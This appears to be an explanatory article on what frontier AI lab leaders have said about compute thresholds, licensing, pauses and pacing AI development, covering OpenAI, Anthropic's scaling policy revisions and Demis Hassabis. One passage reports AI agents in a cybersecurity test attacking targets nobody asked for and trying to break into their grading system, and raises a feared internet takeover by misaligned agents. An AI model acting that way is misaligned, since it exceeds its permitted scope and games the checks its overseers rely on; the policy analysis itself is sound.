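# What frontier AI lab leaders have said about international compute thresholds

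## What is a compute threshold, and what did OpenAI's leaders propose in 2023?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which rules apply. The rules may require the developer to report the training run, test the model for dangerous abilities or hold a licence. Governments began to adopt compute thresholds in 2023. That year, the heads of the companies that train the largest models began to say whether they wanted an international version, and several later took positions on whether AI development itself should slow down or pause. OpenAI's leaders made an early and much-quoted proposal in May 2023.

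### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes a prediction, and about four happen when the training procedure works out how to correct the error.

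A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is roughly the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024. Training it takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That total falls between the two thresholds lawmakers have mostly used, well above 10^25 FLOP but below 10^26. The EU AI Act uses the lower one. By default, it treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The usual threshold in the United States is 10^26. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers above it to report to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same number to determine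 which developers must publish safety information. None of these rules prohibits training a model, however much compute it uses.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test what a model does until it exists. People have since begun to disagree about how well compute still tracks a model's abilities.

### Thresholds, caps and rate limits

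A developer may cross a legal compute threshold as long as it accepts the duties that come with doing so. A compute cap is a stricter limit on training compute, which no training run may exceed, whatever precautions the developer takes. A rate limit is an agreed maximum speed at which the most advanced models may improve, so a model too capable to be allowed this year could be lawful in two years. These differences matter when interpreting what company leaders have said, because a person can want licences for the largest training runs and still oppose any ceiling on their compute.

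Proposals for a cap have come mainly from outside the companies. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, later proposed specific limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under that draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and ban anything larger. Runs above a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and would be monitored, while developers could carry out smaller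 runs freely.

This cap of 10^24 FLOP is low. By the rule of thumb, it is enough to train a model of 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens, and the 400-billion-parameter example would use 36 times that amount. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models from 2025, used roughly four and five times the permitted amount, respectively. They set the cap cautiously because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. They also want the halt to come before a dangerous model exists, since after that regulators would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Under their proposal, people could keep using existing models.

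To enforce these thresholds, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in a common 16-bit format, so a hidden cluster of 16 running at half speed could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

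Better algorithms would still make the cap less effective, because they reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that this amount has historically fallen by a factor of three each year, so they would also restrict some AI research. They think the halt could last decades and acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### "Governance of superintelligence"

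Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Greg Brockman, its president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, signed OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a blog post dated 22 May. They used "superintelligence" to mean systems dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that technology this powerful would need "special treatment and coordination".

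They began with coordination among the leading developers and suggested two ways to achieve it. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. Or the developers could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit "the rate of growth in AI capability at the frontier" to a certain amount per year. Such a rate limit was an unusual suggestion from the heads of a leading company in 2023, but they gave no figure and no way to measure the growth. They also said only that developers "could" do this, which is weaker than calling for it.

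The better-known proposal was for an international authority, with the three writing that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA" for superintelligence efforts. The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare what a state has declared with what they find on site, and the agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council. National regulators, rather than the IAEA, license reactors.

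The body that OpenAI's leaders proposed would deal more directly with developers. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deploy their systems, and set how securely they must guard them. The list of powers ends in "etc.", so it is unclear what else the body could do, but the list does not include a power to forbid training above a certain size.

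These powers would apply to "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". The phrase lists capability first, with compute in brackets as one possible substitute. The three gave compute more weight in the next sentence, writing that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making the idea workable. An inspector can count chips and read electricity meters, much as an IAEA inspector can weigh uranium, but has no comparable instrument for measuring capability.

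Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the rules that the authority might one day impose. Individual countries would then put those rules into law, and the authority would come last. It should deal only with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and leave each country to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

The OpenAI post says companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below the threshold without this kind of regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The systems of 2023 fell below it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever judged the risks of those systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies, and argued that regulating them like systems above the threshold would draw attention away from the systems that mattered. The post gives no number for the threshold, in FLOP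 or any other unit. It also proposes no compute cap, so citing it as support for a ceiling on training is a misreading. Its closest proposal is a yearly limit on capability growth, which would slow the largest developers without setting a permanent maximum size.

The remaining proposals are less detailed. The three leaders called for research into how to make a superintelligence safe, which they described as an open question. They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

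Near the end they explained why they did not want to stop building superintelligence. They expected it to bring enormous benefits, and they thought preventing its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the cost of building it falls every year, the number of developers is growing, and it is part of the path the field is already on. Stopping it, they wrote, would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

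OpenAI's leaders and MIRI's team disagree about whether a cap on compute could be enforced. Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept the surveillance a cap would require, and their draft includes chip registries, inspectors inside data centres, and interviews with researchers. They consider it practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. OpenAI's leaders relied on the same fact when they suggested tracking compute. A world authority that can track compute well enough to audit every large developer has much of what it would need to enforce a cap as well. The stronger part of the OpenAI leaders' case is that training costs are falling, but this also counts against a fixed threshold, since cheaper training would in time bring dangerous models below it.

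### Altman's Senate testimony

The post left open whether compute or capability should define the threshold. Altman had answered that question six days earlier, on 16 May 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, also testified.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman said he would set up a regulator to license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke a licence. He would also write safety standards with specific tests for a model to pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts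 would audit the results.

Senator Lindsey Graham pressed Altman on the power to revoke licences. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), published on the day of the hearing, Graham suggested that the threat of going out of business would be a good incentive, and Altman agreed that this "should be part of what an agency can do". Altman went further here than in the later post. A regulator with this power could stop a company's work because of how the company behaved, but a compliant developer could still train a model of any size.

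Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how a law would define what it regulates. Altman said the easiest way would be to set an amount of compute, though he was "not sure if it's the best". He said the amount would have to change, and he expected it to fall as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he called "harder to do, but I think more accurate". When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman named a model that can persuade or manipulate people and a model that could help create new biological agents, but stressed that he was answering off the cuff.

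In written answers to the senators the following month, Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, and compared this with existing licensing in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He still listed "precisely how to define such models" among the open questions. He also wrote that the models OpenAI sent to an internal safety board for closer review were generally those likely to have much greater or more novel abilities than earlier ones, often because of "significantly superior compute resources" in training. OpenAI was therefore already using extra compute as a rough signal that a model needed more scrutiny, even while Altman told Congress that capability was the better test.

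Senator Dick Durbin doubted that an American agency could do anything about AI from abroad. Marcus favoured a global body, and Altman agreed, admitting that the idea "sounds naive" but citing the IAEA as precedent. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, he based his case on the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive processors, and US power over the companies involved. He thought the United States could set standards first and that other countries would need to take part. He was less attached to a single world organisation than the later post suggests. When Graham raised China, Altman answered, in the transcript by Hendrix, that it need not be a world organisation so long as some set of controls had global effect.

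Senator Josh Hawley asked about a pause. In March 2023 an open letter signed by Elon Musk and Marcus had called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, was not yet training GPT-5, and had no plans to begin within the next six months. But he thought "the frame of the letter is wrong", and questioned whether developers would pause for another six months after the first six. He wanted audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training, "not a calendar-clock pause". He expected that developers would sometimes find something they did not understand and need to stop, but he saw no such reason yet.

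Altman's answer allows for a conditional pause, in which a developer halts because it has failed a stated test. But it commits OpenAI to nothing, because he did not say what finding would trigger the halt or who would judge it. The senators did not press him either. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that "the world won't wait", and Cory Booker predicted that nobody would pause. Even Marcus said he had signed the letter mainly to draw attention to the problem.

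### Criticism and OpenAI's reply

The hearing went well for Altman. Blumenthal told reporters that he was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, a commentary from the same week, quoted that remark and called the licensing plan the centrepiece of Altman's testimony, but as its title shows, it was against adopting such a plan in a hurry. Other people worried about who would gain from the plan.

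Their main worry was regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the agency meant to supervise it or uses the rules to keep competitors out. Hawley told the witnesses that agencies are usually captured and that he would rather let injured people sue. Marcus raised the risk to competitors when Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. He said that heavy requirements only large firms can afford would mean that "we just keep out the little players", according to Hendrix's transcript. Blumenthal doubted that an agency short of money and scientists could keep up with the companies.

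Altman answered the concern about competition by telling Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google", and on the few other developers in the lead. He said that a burden OpenAI could carry but a smaller firm could not would itself be a danger. A high threshold meets this objection for most start-ups, because they train nothing near it. It does little for a well-funded newcomer that wants to train a frontier model, which is the competitor an established company has most reason to fear. It also does not answer Hawley's objection. Altman told Booker that only a few companies would be able to train such models. An agency with so few licence-holders would depend on them for much of its expertise.

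Another objection was that the threshold was too high. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licensing scheme for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do in 2023. The post of 22 May also placed existing systems below the threshold. OpenAI was therefore asking for strict regulation of products it did not yet sell, which would have placed no burden on it in 2023. Montgomery warned the subcommittee about failing to hold companies responsible for harms they were already causing, such as election misinformation, and IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead of a licence for the technology. Hirono was unconvinced by that alternative, because the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. OpenAI's leaders replied in the post that existing law and society's usual approaches could handle present systems, but that superintelligence needed something new.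 That position is coherent if one shares their forecast.

OpenAI's conduct in Europe added to the suspicion. Two days after the post appeared, Altman said in London that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In June 2023 *Time* reported, based on documents it had obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 to soften the draft and had argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the goal of safe AI.

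The lobbying is weaker evidence of bad faith than it may look, because a company that sincerely wanted strict rules only for future superintelligence would have opposed strict rules for GPT-3, just as a company that wanted no regulation would have. A better test is what OpenAI's leaders asked for once rules might bind the models they were about to build. Fortune (2025) compared Altman's two appearances before the Senate and reported that by May 2025 he was asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

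## How did Anthropic move from conditional pauses to calling for a slowdown?

Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a developer might sometimes need to stop, but he did not say what would make OpenAI do so. Four months later, Anthropic committed in writing to stop under a stated condition. It withdrew most of that commitment in February 2026, and by September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

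### The 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP; Anthropic, 2023) offered an alternative to the six-month halt demanded in the open letter of March 2023. Anthropic would continue development until a model reached a stated level of danger, and would then stop if the safeguards for that level were not ready.

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its current model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no significant risk yet. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.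 Anthropic postponed defining the higher levels but promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

Each level required security measures against theft, which had to be in place before training continued, and safeguards for release. If its models advanced faster than these measures, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". "Scaling" included better algorithms as well as more compute, so training a smaller but more capable model would not have avoided the rule. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the RSP.

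Compute determined when Anthropic tested a model. The company used "effective compute", roughly the amount of compute that a model would have needed without any improvement in training techniques. In simplified form:

effective compute ≈ actual training compute × gain in efficiency from better techniques

A model trained with twice the compute of its predecessor, using methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. Anthropic promised to test for the next level's dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run.

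The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous, with a safety buffer of six times in effective compute. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units and the tests would give a warning from 100. A model that passed at 99 units would next be tested at 396, after a fourfold increase, which is past the warning point but still short of the danger. The scheme works only if developers can predict how abilities grow with compute, which Anthropic found it could not do reliably. In its review of the first year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had therefore not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 and extended the three-month interval to six months, but kept the fourfold trigger.

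Anthropic thus used compute to schedule its tests and the results to decide whether training could continue. It set no maximum amount of compute.

### What remains of the pause commitment

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a much narrower one.

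Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but this had not happened in Washington. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels by itself. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

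According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change also reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In 2023 Anthropic had taken nearly the opposite view, writing that catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make such risk acceptable from its own.

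Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the overall rate of AI progress. (Anthropic gives an example of such a doubling: if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.)

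- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

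These promises do not cover the case in which Anthropic is level with a careless rival, where commercial pressure to continue would be greatest. In that case, the company says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. The general commitment it made in 2023 therefore no longer holds.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and the 2023 version allowed it to loosen the policy substantially in an emergency. But the emergency it described, in which a reckless actor such as a rogue state is about to cause a global catastrophe, is far more serious than ordinary competition between companies.

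### A compute threshold for mandatory testing

Anthropic concluded that it could not make the industry safe alone, so it asked governments for binding rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that he had until then mostly supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53, because rules written before the risks were clear could easily have targeted the wrong things. He now thought the risks were clear enough, citing the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find weaknesses in software.

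Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test every model "above a threshold of compute" for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei gave no figure for the threshold in the essay.

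The legislative proposal that came with it does contain a compute threshold. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, provided that they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, the two open models that MIRI's team discussed, used about half of Anthropic's proposed threshold or less. Anthropic acknowledged that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The financial test would exempt small companies, but also a little-known developer that trained a very large model without much revenue or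 research spending.

This threshold triggers oversight but does not cap training. The proposed penalties are fines, bans on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government, but Amodei also wanted democracies to form a coalition that would coordinate the policies in his essay, including the testing rules, and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. This is close to an international compute threshold, but it would begin among allies instead of under a world agency like the one OpenAI's leaders had proposed. Coalition members would share chips and deny them to adversaries. Amodei added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures, which he did not specify.

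### Why Amodei came to support a slowdown

Three months later, Amodei wanted to slow development as well as change the conditions for release. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of misalignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers had plenty to study in the models of 2026. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment work.

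This explains why a pause in 2023 might have produced little useful research. It is less convincing as a complete case against a pause, because in 2026 Amodei also valued extra time for public deliberation. Governments could have used extra time in 2023 too, and their slowness was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the RSP.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer of 2026, he wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second development was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and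 tried to break into the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was similarly misaligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He noted that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately and without waiting for others.
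2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this coordination would need government support, because competitors cannot always lawfully agree to slow down together.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

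The second step revives the yearly limit on capability growth that OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023. Amodei was more insistent, writing that the slowdown must happen. He also stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

### China and export controls

The global step depends above all on China. Amodei (2026) described it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also backed three bills on chips and export controls, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and argued that the American lead was large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

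Export controls are the part of Amodei's programme that most directly restricts compute, but they limit who can obtain it and leave American companies free to train models of any size. A negotiated compute threshold would apply the same rule to the US and China. In a separate analysis of where US–China competition might stand in 2028, Anthropic called for tighter controls on Chinese developers' access to compute so that democracies could secure a commanding lead.

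The two aims can support each other, since a larger lead gives American companies more room to slow down. They can also conflict. China has less reason to accept limits on its progress from a country that openly intends to stay ahead, and it would probably have to admit foreign inspectors to prove it was complying. Amodei regarded embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment to pace development, but it is hard to imagine Beijing giving foreign evaluators the same access as employees at a Chinese laboratory.

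Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but questioned Amodei's understanding of the race. He found the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He objected that Amodei had not explained how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh these other factors.

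### The November proposals

Amodei opened the November essay by defending the decision to build advanced AI at all, and wrote that stopping or pausing development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

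He then outlined five principles for American legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would control the pace of progress at the frontier, including through speed limits to stop recursive self-improvement from running its full course. Governments could also block risky training, whereas Anthropic's June framework had focused on release. Blocking a dangerous training run is compatible with his opposition to a general pause, because it is a conditional pause much like the one Anthropic had promised to impose on itself in 2023, though a government could apply the rule to every company.

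The most concrete speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. This would allow at most about four cycles a year with a 90-day wait, or about six with a 60-day wait. Inspectors could check the dates without measuring the model's abilities precisely, although somebody would still have to decide which models were "much stronger". The wait would not limit the size of each improvement, so a developer could comply and still make very fast progress by taking bigger steps.

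Neither the three September steps nor the five November principles include a compute cap. Amodei wants to limit the speed of progress, but Anthropic has not yet settled how to measure it. The company's experience with the RSP suggests this will be difficult, because its researchers often could not tell whether a model had crossed a fixed threshold, let alone how fast it was approaching one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that date.

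Anthropic also acted on its own, adopting a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposed for the industry, and delaying a pretraining run, the first and usually largest stage of training. It postponed the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay if he was dissatisfied with progress by January. The delay applied to general release, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), though some headlines called it a pause. Postponing a release does not by itself stop a company from using the model for its own research, the use that worries Amodei most.

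The postponement is still evidence that Anthropic will sometimes delay a release when the law doesn't require it. How much the delay cost the company is less clear, because Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

### Criticism and Amodei's answers

Mowshowitz thought the proposals did too little for safety. Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He conceded that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its idea of the top was "still woefully inadequate". He also thought Amodei had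 asserted, without arguing for it, that careful engineering could make the risks very small.

They disagree about how hard alignment is. If careful work over an extra year or two would solve most of the problem, Amodei's measures might provide enough time. But a wait of two or three months between models is far too short if nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Amodei promised to stop if he lost confidence, but he did not name the evidence that would change his mind, so the promise does little to settle the disagreement.

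Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, objected to letting companies design the rules at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought his proposals all benefited Anthropic, which was then ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He expected the company to revise the proposals whenever they got in its way, and the history of the RSP gives that prediction some support.

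He criticized embedded evaluators more specifically. He argued that bank supervisors work because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic employees will eventually apply for jobs there. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. He also doubted the independence of METR, the evaluation group that Amodei had named as an example. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped Anthropic design the original RSP in 2023.

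Karpf went too far in writing that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already called for a regulator with the power to block releases, and in November he made embedded evaluators one of his principles for legislation. That answers the complaint about government force. Pay and career incentives are a harder problem, though Anthropic had suggested some remedies in June: a common industry fund to pay evaluators, a waiting period before they could take jobs with developers, and random assignment of the best-rated evaluators.

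David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Amodei had already written in September that Anthropic kept advocating regulation even when critics accused it of hype or regulatory capture. The rules he asked for are a better defense. A company that wanted to control its regulator would normally prefer a single weak federal law that overrode state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei argued, in passages that Mowshowitz quoted with approval, that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the new law should not protect AI companies from liability. But as with Altman's licensing plan, a well-funded newcomer would find the rules harder to afford than an established developer would.

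## What have Altman, Hassabis and other lab leaders said about international coordination?

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of 12 September 2026, and leaders of three rival companies had endorsed it by that evening. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after publication, Altman agreed early in the afternoon "that we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, followed at seven. None of them named an amount of compute. They had come to this position in different ways and meant different things by it.

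### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis has talked more about institutions than about thresholds. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that the world should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments but has no regulatory power. He hoped this would be followed by an AI safety equivalent of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where member states share the cost of experiments that none could easily afford alone, and perhaps one day by an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit models.

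By early 2025 Hassabis was putting more emphasis on CERN as a model. He advocated "a kind of CERN for AGI", in which the best researchers from many countries would work together at the frontier to make AGI as safe as possible. A second body, like the IAEA, would monitor unsafe projects elsewhere. A third, which he compared to a technical version of the UN, would give many countries a say in how people use the resulting systems. The monitoring body matters most for compute thresholds, because its inspectors would need a rule for deciding which projects to examine. OpenAI's leaders had suggested basing such a rule on capability or compute, but Hassabis did not propose one.

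Hassabis was not optimistic about reaching international agreement. According to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement "seems to be very difficult for the world to do". He gave climate change as an example.

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," he answered, adding that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. According to a summary by Stellar Moments, a website of interview notes, he also said on a panel there that he would prefer "a slightly slower pace", but that this would take international coordination.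 A pause by every company and country is such a demanding condition that his answer did not commit Google DeepMind to anything.

Hassabis also saw shortages of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as a constraint that needed no agreement. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that they were limiting how fast companies could expand. But a shortage restricts compute for careful and careless developers alike, and it ends when factories catch up with demand.

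Hassabis spoke more urgently as the year went on. According to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he said in January that it was very premature for Musk to talk of a singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control. In a conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he said he expected people to realise in ten years that they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs.

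Hassabis made his most specific proposal in July, in an essay called "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age". He wanted the United States to set up a standards body that would review frontier models before release and coordinate action across the industry if serious risks emerged (ChinaTechNews, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog*, 2026). That action could include slowing the industry down (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). Hassabis wanted AI companies to fund the body and technical experts to staff it, under government oversight. This arrangement resembles FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Those firms pay for FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it.

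Industry funding could pay for the scientists that Senator Blumenthal doubted a public agency could afford, but it would also make the regulator dependent on the companies it regulated. The plan uses capability as its trigger because Hassabis worried about what future models might do in cyberattacks, biology and nuclear weapons.

An American body does not meet the condition Hassabis set at Davos, although it could be a first step. He stopped running Google DeepMind day to day that summer and used the time to promote the idea to governments and other labs, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026). His reply to Amodei in September was more guarded than Musk's or Altman's: "The details need working through, but the direction is correct".

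### Sam Altman since 2023

Altman came closest to endorsing a limit on compute itself before he testified to the Senate. In his February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". By May, he and his co-founders were writing about the growth of capability instead.

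Altman again suggested a threshold based on size in May 2024, on the *All-In* podcast. He wanted an international agency to make sure that the most powerful systems got reasonable safety testing, because he expected frontier models to become capable of significant global harm in the not-so-distant future. He was also very nervous about regulatory overreach, so he gave an example of an acceptable threshold that would spare start-ups: covering only models trained on computers that cost more than $10 billion, or $100 billion.

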